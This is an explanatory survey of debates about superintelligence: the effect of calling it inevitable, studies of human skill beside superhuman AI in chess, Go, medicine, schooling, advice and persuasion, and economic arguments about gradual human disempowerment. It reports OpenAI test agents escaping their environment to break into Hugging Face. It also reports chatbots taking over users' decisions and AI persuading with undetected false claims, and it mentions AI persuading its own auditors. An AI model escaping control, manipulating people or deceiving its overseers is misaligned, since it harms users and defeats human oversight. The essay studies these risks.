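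Many people who take superintelligence seriously want its developers to be more accountable. Aguirre would hold companies strictly liable for the most dangerous systems. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want, so they have reason to ask before acting and to let people switch them off. Yudkowsky and Soares blame the companies and governments that would let someone build a superintelligence.

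Describing a machine as self-directed need not excuse its owner. OpenAI's agents chose their own steps when they attacked Hugging Face, but OpenAI had built the agents, designed the test and failed to secure the environment they escaped from. The critics' warning applies when a company mentions only the agents' choices.

### The effect of calling it inevitable

Vinge wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. Weizenbaum had already attacked this way of thinking in 1976, calling the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". If nobody can change the outcome, the people working towards it need not ask whether they should stop.

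The word "can" makes Vinge's statement hard to test. If "can" means only that a singularity is technically possible, the statement is a bold prediction that people will do whatever they are able to do. Human cloning is one counterexample. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but thirty years later nobody is known to have cloned a human, partly because many countries have banned it. If "can" also means that nobody will prevent a singularity, the statement is true but almost trivial.

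Vinge's argument from competition is better than his slogan. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first babies with edited genes, although most of his colleagues considered this unacceptable. A court sent him to prison, but the babies had already been born. A ban on superintelligence might likewise fail if a single developer broke it, and the commercial and military rewards for doing so would be much greater than any from editing embryos.

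OpenAI's pauses in 2026 do not refute Vinge, because they were short and its rivals could carry on. A fair test would require all the leading developers to stop for years while still able to continue. But people were still deciding when to stop, and similar decisions by more companies could change when a singularity happens and what kind of machine starts it.

A singularity could also become inevitable because of what people choose to build first. Chalmers considers the possibility that the first machine more intelligent than any person might strongly value creating still more intelligent ones, and he accepts that a singularity might then be inevitable. If a machine with that goal came later, other machines of similar ability might be able to control it.

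O'Sullivan argues that talk of inevitability helps bring about what it predicts, and calls this "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors put money into general AI because it seems near, researchers join the companies that seem to be building the future, and governments put off regulation to avoid handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research then lose money and staff, which makes the prediction look more plausible. These people may be responding sensibly to what they expect everyone else to do, like savers who empty their accounts because they think a bank is about to fail, and they need not feel powerless. This explanation is plausible, but he does not measure how much of the investment depends on the forecasts. Some investors may have put money in only because AI products were selling well.

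He also claims that the public develops "learned helplessness", a belief that ordinary people cannot influence technology and have to leave it to experts. The term comes from experiments in the 1960s in which the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave dogs inescapable electric shocks. Many of the dogs later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided by jumping over a barrier. The dogs had learned from experience that nothing they did made any difference, and the experiments do not show that hearing a prediction has the same effect.

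Klainerman writes that predictions like Tsimerman's are demoralizing young mathematicians, some of whom wonder whether they still have a future in the field. He teaches young mathematicians, so he is in a good position to notice, but he did not survey them. It would also be hard to separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the results. When OpenAI released hundreds of papers in October 2026, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described his field of research as "annihilated". A student who gave up mathematics that month might have been reacting to the papers rather than the predictions.

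Alarming forecasts can also move people to act. In September 2026 the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon accused AI companies of risking human extinction. Klainerman reports that Coxon's posts received more than 170 million views within days and that politicians began to talk about aggressive federal oversight. Klainerman disapproves of the alarm, but the reaction he describes was the opposite of helplessness. However, Coxon was warning about something people could still prevent, so the reaction does not show how people respond when told they cannot prevent something.

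No study seems to have measured whether calling superintelligence inevitable makes people less willing to resist it. The closest evidence comes from research on public policy. In 2012 the psychologists Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons published experiments in which participants read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some also read that the limits would definitely come into force, and others that they probably would. Participants who thought the change was certain liked it more than those who had read nothing about its chances, while those who thought it was only likely liked it less.

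If people react to AI in the same way, Vinge's "it will" could make them more accepting of a singularity, while a forecast that left them some chance of preventing it could make them resist. But a speed limit is a small matter compared with the end of the human era, and the experiments measured attitudes rather than actions. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give randomly chosen readers the same forecast about superintelligence, describe it to half of them as certain and to the other half as still preventable, and count how many in each group wrote to their representatives.

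## Experiments on human skill and judgment when machines do better

Chess and Go players have lived for years with programs that no person can beat. More recently, researchers have run experiments on doctors, students, programmers and debaters who work with AI or compete against it. Most of these studies cover a few systems over hours or months, on tasks where people can still check the results. They cannot show what life would be like under a superintelligence, whose work people might be unable to check. But they can show what happens to skill and judgment when a machine overtakes people at one task, so they bear on the performance claim and, less directly, on the claims about redundancy and power. (They do not touch the worth claim.)

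### Chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov tried something close to the human-computer chess teams that Vinge had proposed as intelligence amplification. In León, Spain, he and Veselin Topalov each played with a chess program and a database of past games. They drew 3–3, according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online account of these events. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, and he later wrote that the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. The weaker player gained more from amplification in this case, although Vinge's reviewer had feared that it would create an elite.

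The León events ended in 2002. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won the first, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov concluded that a good method of working with the machines had mattered more than chess skill or a powerful computer.

No single match marks when programs alone overtook teams of humans and programs. Gwern dates the change to about 2007, but Kelly reported that in a 2014 freestyle tournament the teams won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42. Those totals depend on how many of each kind entered, so they don't show which was stronger, but they are evidence against a date as early as 2007. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs for days over each move, nearly every game now ends in a draw, which leaves very little for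 the human partner to add. The partnership was useful for about ten years by Gwern's date, and for longer by Kelly's figures. Licklider had guessed that the equivalent period for thinking in general would be 15 years.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016. He retired three years later, saying that even if he became the best player, there was an entity that nobody could defeat. Many other professionals kept playing and got better.

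*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. It used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move changed the player's chances of winning compared with the move KataGo would have chosen. The quality of the players' decisions hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017.

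The players might have memorized the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory could not help. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had reached a sequence new to the data by move 21. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier. On the study's index of quality, new moves were on average 0.61 points worse than familiar ones before the programs arrived, and only about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

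The study had no comparison group of professionals who had never seen the programs, so something else could have contributed to the improvement. KataGo was also used to evaluate the moves, and players who had trained with similar programs may have learned which moves it rates highly as well as improving their judgment. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game. Still, the improvement was large and immediately followed decades of almost no change.

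Machines have played Go better than humans since 2016, yet human play has improved. But professional Go players have an unusual reason to learn from a better machine, since they have to play without it, whereas doctors and programmers can usually use one while they work.

### Beating the person and beating the machine

People who use AI often do better than people who do not, but not necessarily better than the AI alone. The table shows an example from two experiments with the same design, in which participants saw an AI system's answer before giving their own.

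| Share of correct answers | Spotting fake hotel reviews | Identifying birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Person with AI | 69% | 90% |
| Gain over the person alone | 14 points | 9 points |
| Gain over the better of the two | −4 points | 9 points |

The AI helped people with both tasks, but a website that wanted to catch fake reviews would have made fewer mistakes by using the AI alone.

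The hotel teams could have done much better. If a person's mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of them would be right about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, and a person who always knew which to believe could reach those figures. The bird teams achieved most of that possible gain, but the hotel teams did worse than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) suggests that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine's answer.

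Their paper combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses differences in standard deviations so that results measured in different ways, such as accuracy and quality ratings, can be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI alone was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

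This result is awkward for anyone who hopes to keep people in charge by giving them the final decision, as more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined did. As AI improves, more tasks will come to resemble the hotel reviews, and the person who decides will make the results worse on average. Keeping that person might still be worthwhile. The experiments measured things like accuracy and error, and a patient may accept a few more errors to have a doctor who can listen to her objections. People and AI could also be given separate parts of the task in advance, as Licklider had proposed. Only three of the experiments did this. Those combinations did slightly better than the better partner alone, but the gain could easily have been due to chance.

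Most of these experiments predate today's chatbots. A 2025 study of language models by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found an even larger gap between the machine alone and people using it. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Many users left out important details or did not pick the right suggestion from several. Newer models may ask better questions. In METR's experiment the same year, programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it.

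### Doctors who use AI every other day

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI. The difference is six patients in every hundred, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

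The study compared 1,443 examinations from before and after AI was introduced, so something other than AI could have caused the drop in adenoma detection. For example, the later patients were younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or the mix of patients may have played a part. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, hardly changed.

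A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of at least 5 mm.

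| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors seem to have kept part of their improvement after the AI was removed, but the apparent gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The three who had found the fewest polyps at the start did few of the later examinations, which raised the group's average.

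Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may therefore be a lapse of attention that passes once doctors stop using AI. The studies may also have measured different things. If the Polish doctors mostly missed small growths, the Norwegian count of polyps over 5 mm would not pick up the same problem. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a real decline. For the experienced doctors, its confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

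A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal", though doctors' skills may change over three years for many other reasons. Scientific American reported that deskilling was starting to happen in medicine, and cited a US survey in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The evidence does not yet support that level of worry, at least in colonoscopy.

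### Students who never learn the skill

Students who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill that experienced doctors could lose. The evidence on students is stronger because researchers have randomly assigned people to use AI.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some classes practised with their usual materials, some with a version of ChatGPT, and others with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers. All of the students then took a test without AI.

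KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test. Students with a tutor version solved 127% more practice problems and did as well on the test as those without AI. Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

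The study covered one school, one subject and an early model, and it tested students straight after practice, so it does not show what they would remember a year later. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned. This may be the most worrying finding for human agency, because people who do not realize they have failed to understand something have less reason to go back to it.

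Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect in adults. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference may have been chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score well, while those who had it write the code tended to score badly. The study was small, covered a single session and did not study the programmers in their jobs.

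The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a programmer most needs to supervise an AI that writes code. If many programmers learned their trade this way, they might keep the formal power to approve or reject the AI's work while becoming less able to use that power well. That would give some support to the power claim, though a quiz after one session is far from enough to establish it.

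Nobody yet knows whether AI is affecting people's skills on a large scale. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that AI companies' usage data cannot answer the question because they record what people do with AI, not what they could do without it. Controlled experiments measure people's unaided skill directly, but only in small groups and artificial settings. Fan proposes combining the two. Volunteers would share their usage records and take regular tests without AI, while researchers varied whether the AI gave them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work.

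### Handing personal decisions to Claude

People also ask AI for advice on decisions that have no correct answer, such as whether to leave a partner. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Claude for signs that the advice might be taking decisions away from people. An automated tool analysed the conversations so that nobody had to read them.

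They looked for three problems, which they illustrate with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might falsely convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. Or she might be short of time and let it write her public comment, which then doesn't reflect what she thinks. In each case she may do something she later regrets.

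Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health. In some conversations, users asked Claude more than fifty times for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, and apparently sent what it wrote. Others called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Some users later regretted sending messages Claude had written, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

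Even a low rate can affect many people. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation a week and one in 2,000 went badly wrong, that would be 400,000 bad conversations a week. But the study mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. It also didn't compare the chatbot's advice with what people get from friends, horoscopes or the internet, some of which is surely worse. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic when the study was published, though its findings are unflattering to the company.

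Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common during that period, perhaps because different people were leaving ratings or because users had come to trust AI more. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which is some evidence for Drexler's warning that companies may earn more from advice that people like. A company that trains its models to please users in the short term may train them to take over decisions that users would be better off making themselves.

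This is the power claim on a personal scale, except that the users could close the window at any time, and some of them may have wanted to be told what to do. The researchers do not count all deference as a loss, and they do not count the disappearance of skills that people no longer need, such as navigating by the stars.

### Persuasion by AI

The people in those conversations had come to Claude for help. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can change people's minds when instructed to do so. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

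In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders shifted opinions, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
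|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

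The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when they were being misled, as the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up.

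The debaters were coached in two four-hour sessions, in which they practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which may have been chance. Eight hours is very little compared with the years Go professionals have spent studying with programs. Go players can also adopt a better move as soon as they understand it, whereas a debater who knows exactly what the AI would write still has to type it. Superhuman machines may therefore improve human skill much more where their advantage comes from better ideas than where it comes from speed.

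Five to ten months later, among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers who read long messages from a stranger for 14 minutes, which few voters would do. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, though a real campaign worker could. Friends or people speaking face to face might also do better against an AI.

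These experiments support the performance claim for persuasion by text. They also bear on the power claim, because people who cannot pick out the good arguments among many doubtful ones have less control over what they end up wanting. But people decided what the AI argued for in every conversation, so those people gained the power. Hackenburg and colleagues think such power could go to whoever can afford the most persuasive systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will defend. They add that cheap and widely available systems might instead help small charities and grassroots activists compete with richer rivals. They also mention a risk closer to the singularity writers' fears, that an AI with aims of its own could use persuasion on the people who are supposed to audit it. The committee in the kidney trial would have trouble noticing this, because it learned most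 of what it knew from the agent's reports.

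## Arguments that people could lose influence as machines replace their work

AI overtook Go players and debaters at one task each, and people could still earn a living at others. Economists have asked what would happen if machines became better at every task. Whether people would still be paid to work depends on how cheap the machines are. If nobody needed their work, people could also lose their say in how the world runs, depending on why governments and companies serve them now.

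### How a worse worker can still earn a wage

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. The same reasoning applies to a person and a machine.

Suppose a clinic has only one employee, Maria, and one computer, which it can run for six hours a day. Each patient needs a scan read and a letter written to explain it. The computer does both tasks far faster than Maria.

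| | Computer | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Scans read per hour | 100 | 5 |
| Letters written per hour | 50 | 10 |

Working alone, the computer spends two hours on scans and four on letters, and handles 200 patients. If Maria spends six hours writing letters, she finishes 60. The computer then has more time for scans, and together they handle 240 patients. If she read scans instead, the total would be only 210. Her comparative advantage is in letters, because that is where she is least far behind the computer. If the clinic earns £3 per patient, her work brings in an extra £120 a day, so the clinic can afford to pay her up to £20 an hour.

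Machines could therefore outperform people at every task without making anyone redundant. But Maria's wage depends on the clinic having only six hours of computer time. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the clinic might rent more computers. The computer writes letters five times as fast as Maria does, so an hour of her work saves 12 minutes of computer time. The clinic would then pay her no more for that hour than it costs to rent a computer for 12 minutes.

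| Price of an hour of computer time | Most the clinic would pay Maria per hour |
|---|---|
| £100 | £20 |
| £40 | £8 |
| £10 | £2 |
| £1 | £0.20 |

If Maria needs £8 an hour for food and rent, she cannot live on her wages once computer time costs less than £40 an hour. Ricardo's principle still holds if computer time falls to £1 an hour, since writing letters is still the best use of her working day, but it doesn't guarantee her enough pay to live on. Similarly, working horses may always have had a comparative advantage over tractors in some kinds of farm work, but keeping a horse came to cost more than its work was worth. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960.

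However, £2 might buy Maria more than it does today, because machines would also make many of the things she buys cheaper. Her standard of living would then depend on the price of things that machines cannot easily produce, such as land.

### Wages when machines can do all essential work

In *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what would happen to wages in the long run if computing power kept growing and machines could do any useful work given enough of it. Restrepo also sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic.

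Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If it doesn't, its price will rise without limit. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can grow without more of it. His examples include hospitality, literature, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

Restrepo argues that machines would eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, although people might work alongside them. A division of this work by comparative advantage, with machines doing some kinds and people doing the rest, would not last. If machines produced the energy and people grew the food, the supply of energy would rise with computing power while the supply of food stayed roughly the same. Growth could continue only if machines started farming too.

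A person's work would then be worth the computing power it saved, as Maria's is. In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A · (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's total computing power, H is the computing power it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from each unit of computing power. Workers together earn A · H, and their share of all income is H / (Q + H). If the population stays the same, H is fixed while Q keeps growing, so labour's share falls towards zero even though total wages do not fall. The rest of the income goes to whoever owns the computers.

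Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21, equivalent to between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Even if someone discovered tomorrow how to automate every job, there would be far too few chips to do it, and in this model people would still earn almost all the income. Computing power would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, unless software could do their work more efficiently than a brain does. The ultimate limit on computing power may be around 10^54 operations per second, and at that level labour's share of income would be negligible.

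People could keep much of the supplementary work because they would do it so cheaply that automating it would waste computing power. Their wages could never rise above the cost of replacing them.

Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn more than they did before the machines arrived. He imagines some of them setting up a zone without AI and producing things as people used to. They could earn their old wages there, so competitive employers outside must pay at least as much in total. Some individuals could still lose badly. For example, surgeons' pay would drop suddenly if programmers discovered how to automate the last task that only surgeons could do.

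The zone also needs land and energy, and its inhabitants would have to compete for them with the owners of data centres. Restrepo acknowledges that his result does not hold if such resources are scarce. He thinks the loss would be limited because machines would help to expand the supply and because the combined income from wages and land would still rise, though that total could rise without helping people who own no land.

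In Restrepo's model, the economy would no longer need human work, but employers would go on paying for it, so the model supports only half of the claim that people would become redundant. He concludes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed," and contrasts this with the present, when the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working.

### From redundancy to the loss of power

People could still govern even if they earned little. In Moravec's 1994 paper, retired humans do no necessary work but vote to tax the robot companies that support them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that such an arrangement would not last.

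Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, though far from everything. People achieve this partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but the researchers think it matters more that these systems cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. It pays for schools partly because educated workers produce more, and it has to avoid enraging the families its police officers come from. A company needs staff who could leave and customers with wages to spend. Even a harmful ideology can spread only if enough of its followers stay alive.

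If machines could do all of this work better or more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that replaced them, and a country with human officers would fear defeat by one with automated forces. This could happen without anyone intending harm or any machine seizing power. Once the replacement was complete, strikes would achieve nothing, most taxes would come from AI companies, and there would be no soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Citizens might still vote, but a government would have much less to lose by ignoring the result.

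AI would also strengthen existing bad incentives. For example, a company that profits from addictive videos could use AI to find the most addictive ones faster.

Attempts to solve the problem in one part of society might make it worse in another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could afford to live, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Moravec's pensioners are in this position, which he presented as comfortable.

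Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In one, people grow richer but make fewer and fewer important decisions. In the other, AI companies outbid people for land and energy until people cannot afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. The second outcome requires the kind of scarcity that Restrepo set aside in his main result.

The most useful historical evidence for these arguments comes from "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so have less need of their citizens' taxes. Many oil-rich governments are autocratic, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them more autocratic. Retired people in rich democracies also complicate these arguments, since they do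 little paid work but have a great deal of political influence. However, they live among younger people who do work and who expect to retire one day. The evidence suggests that a government's need for its people is one source of their power, and that established institutions can sometimes compensate when that need declines.

### Who would lose power, and to whom

One objection is that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to their owners, who could have other AI systems invest it. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, replied in an interview with Robert Wiblin that the English aristocracy owned the land and had all the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Kings also once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads.

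These examples show that owning the old sources of wealth does not guarantee a share in the new ones. But the wealth and power that aristocrats and kings lost went to other people, such as factory owners and elected politicians, and humanity as a whole has never experienced a comparable loss.

It is also unclear how the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would lose control. They would have strong reasons to keep it, and if their AI systems were honest, they would get plenty of warning that they were losing it. They are also few enough to negotiate with one another. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to overcome such caution, and they think society could drift away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions. But they do not explain in much detail how a president or chief executive would lose control.

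It therefore seems more likely that a small group would end up with the power than that nobody would, unless the machines deceived the people they worked for. If a small group did, the power claim would, strictly speaking, be false because some people would still decide what happens, but everyone else would have lost their influence.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people cannot rely on governments to restrain companies, or on the public to restrain governments, because the influence these groups have on one another can do harm as easily as good. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape the law and public attitudes.

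In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that scenarios of gradual decline contain many processes that make matters worse and none that counteract them, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organize, and others to organize against them, well before machines can do everything. Countries might then go in different directions, and some might reverse course.

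His objection makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it is not very reassuring. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a breakdown in the normal course of society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, and he thinks this breakdown could be more disruptive than the AI itself. Resistance also works best while workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders, so its success would depend heavily on timing.

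Handing decisions to machines might sometimes serve people well. If an honest AI system ran a hospital better than its managers did, the patients would have good reason to prefer it. Their agency would depend on whether they could tell if it began to treat them badly, and could then replace it.

### Slow adoption and human supervisors

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that machines will replace people so quickly or so completely. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little when they just swapped a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their factories and how people worked in them.

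Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the effects of AI to take decades, because organizations change much more slowly than software does. Errors slow adoption further in medicine and other fields where mistakes can cause serious harm. For example, many hospitals had installed a program for predicting sepsis before an outside study found that it missed two-thirds of cases. They also cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults said they had used generative AI, although it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours.

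Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines take over more tasks, more human jobs will consist of controlling AI by specifying what it should do, monitoring it and checking the results. Industrialization similarly moved many people from physical labour to running machines. On this view, AI remains a tool throughout the economy, and people stay necessary and keep their power because somebody has to supervise it.

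The argument that change will be slow is strong for hospitals but weaker for a software company that can start using a new model the day it is released. Supervising AI may also employ few people, since Anthropic already uses other AI systems to do most of the checking of its agents.

In a 2026 experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents handled the engineering but showed poor research judgment, which gives this position some support. On the other side, in the break-in at Hugging Face that July, a leading AI company failed to control its own agents during a test.

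In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint article with several of the people behind *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. The two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do almost everything people can, and that a system that could do so would not be normal if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is also mostly about how far machines will replace human work, rather than what would follow if they replaced it completely.

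### Imitating people or adding to what they can do

Even if AI spreads quickly, it need not replace workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap* that AI researchers, employers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate people. He named the trap after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. Researchers like imitation as a goal because they can easily measure machines against human performance, and employers like it because they can cut wage bills. Governments encourage imitation, perhaps without meaning to, by taxing labour more heavily than capital.

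Brynjolfsson asks readers to imagine that an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job of the time. People would have had plenty of free time and all the clay pots they wanted, but no vaccines, aircraft or telephones. He concludes that machines create more value in the long run by letting people do new things than by replacing them in existing work.

Brynjolfsson makes an argument about power that resembles the one Kulveit and colleagues made three years later. He argues that workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines when machines can replace them, but can insist on a share of the gain when they and the machines achieve more together. He thinks taxes and research funding can influence whether machines replace workers or work with them, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to determine the outcome.

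In chess, people who teamed up with machines eventually had almost nothing to add, which suggests that such partnerships may not last. Choosing in advance whether a machine will complement people or replace them is also harder than Brynjolfsson implies. For example, a program that drafts letters complements a lawyer who spends the time she saves on her clients, but it replaces the assistant who used to draft them.

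### Young workers in exposed jobs

If employers had begun to need fewer people, payroll records should show it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked between 3.5 and 5 million American employees each month up to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect and divided them into five groups.

They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the most exposed group of occupations, it rose by about 4%.

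Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. This left young people's employment in the exposed jobs 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. A year earlier, the gap had been 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed.

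Other things also changed after 2022. Fortune reported that economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, which make companies more reluctant to hire. Other researchers blamed remote work, which may make junior staff harder to train. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested such explanations by comparing young people's employment in the most and least exposed groups of occupations, then adjusting for other differences between the jobs.

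| What the comparison adjusts for | How far the most exposed jobs fell behind the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap on this measure, remote work explains a little, and education explains about half. The education result is hard to interpret. Something else might have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI might be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at college, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. After adjusting for all three factors, the margin of error is wide enough to include no gap.

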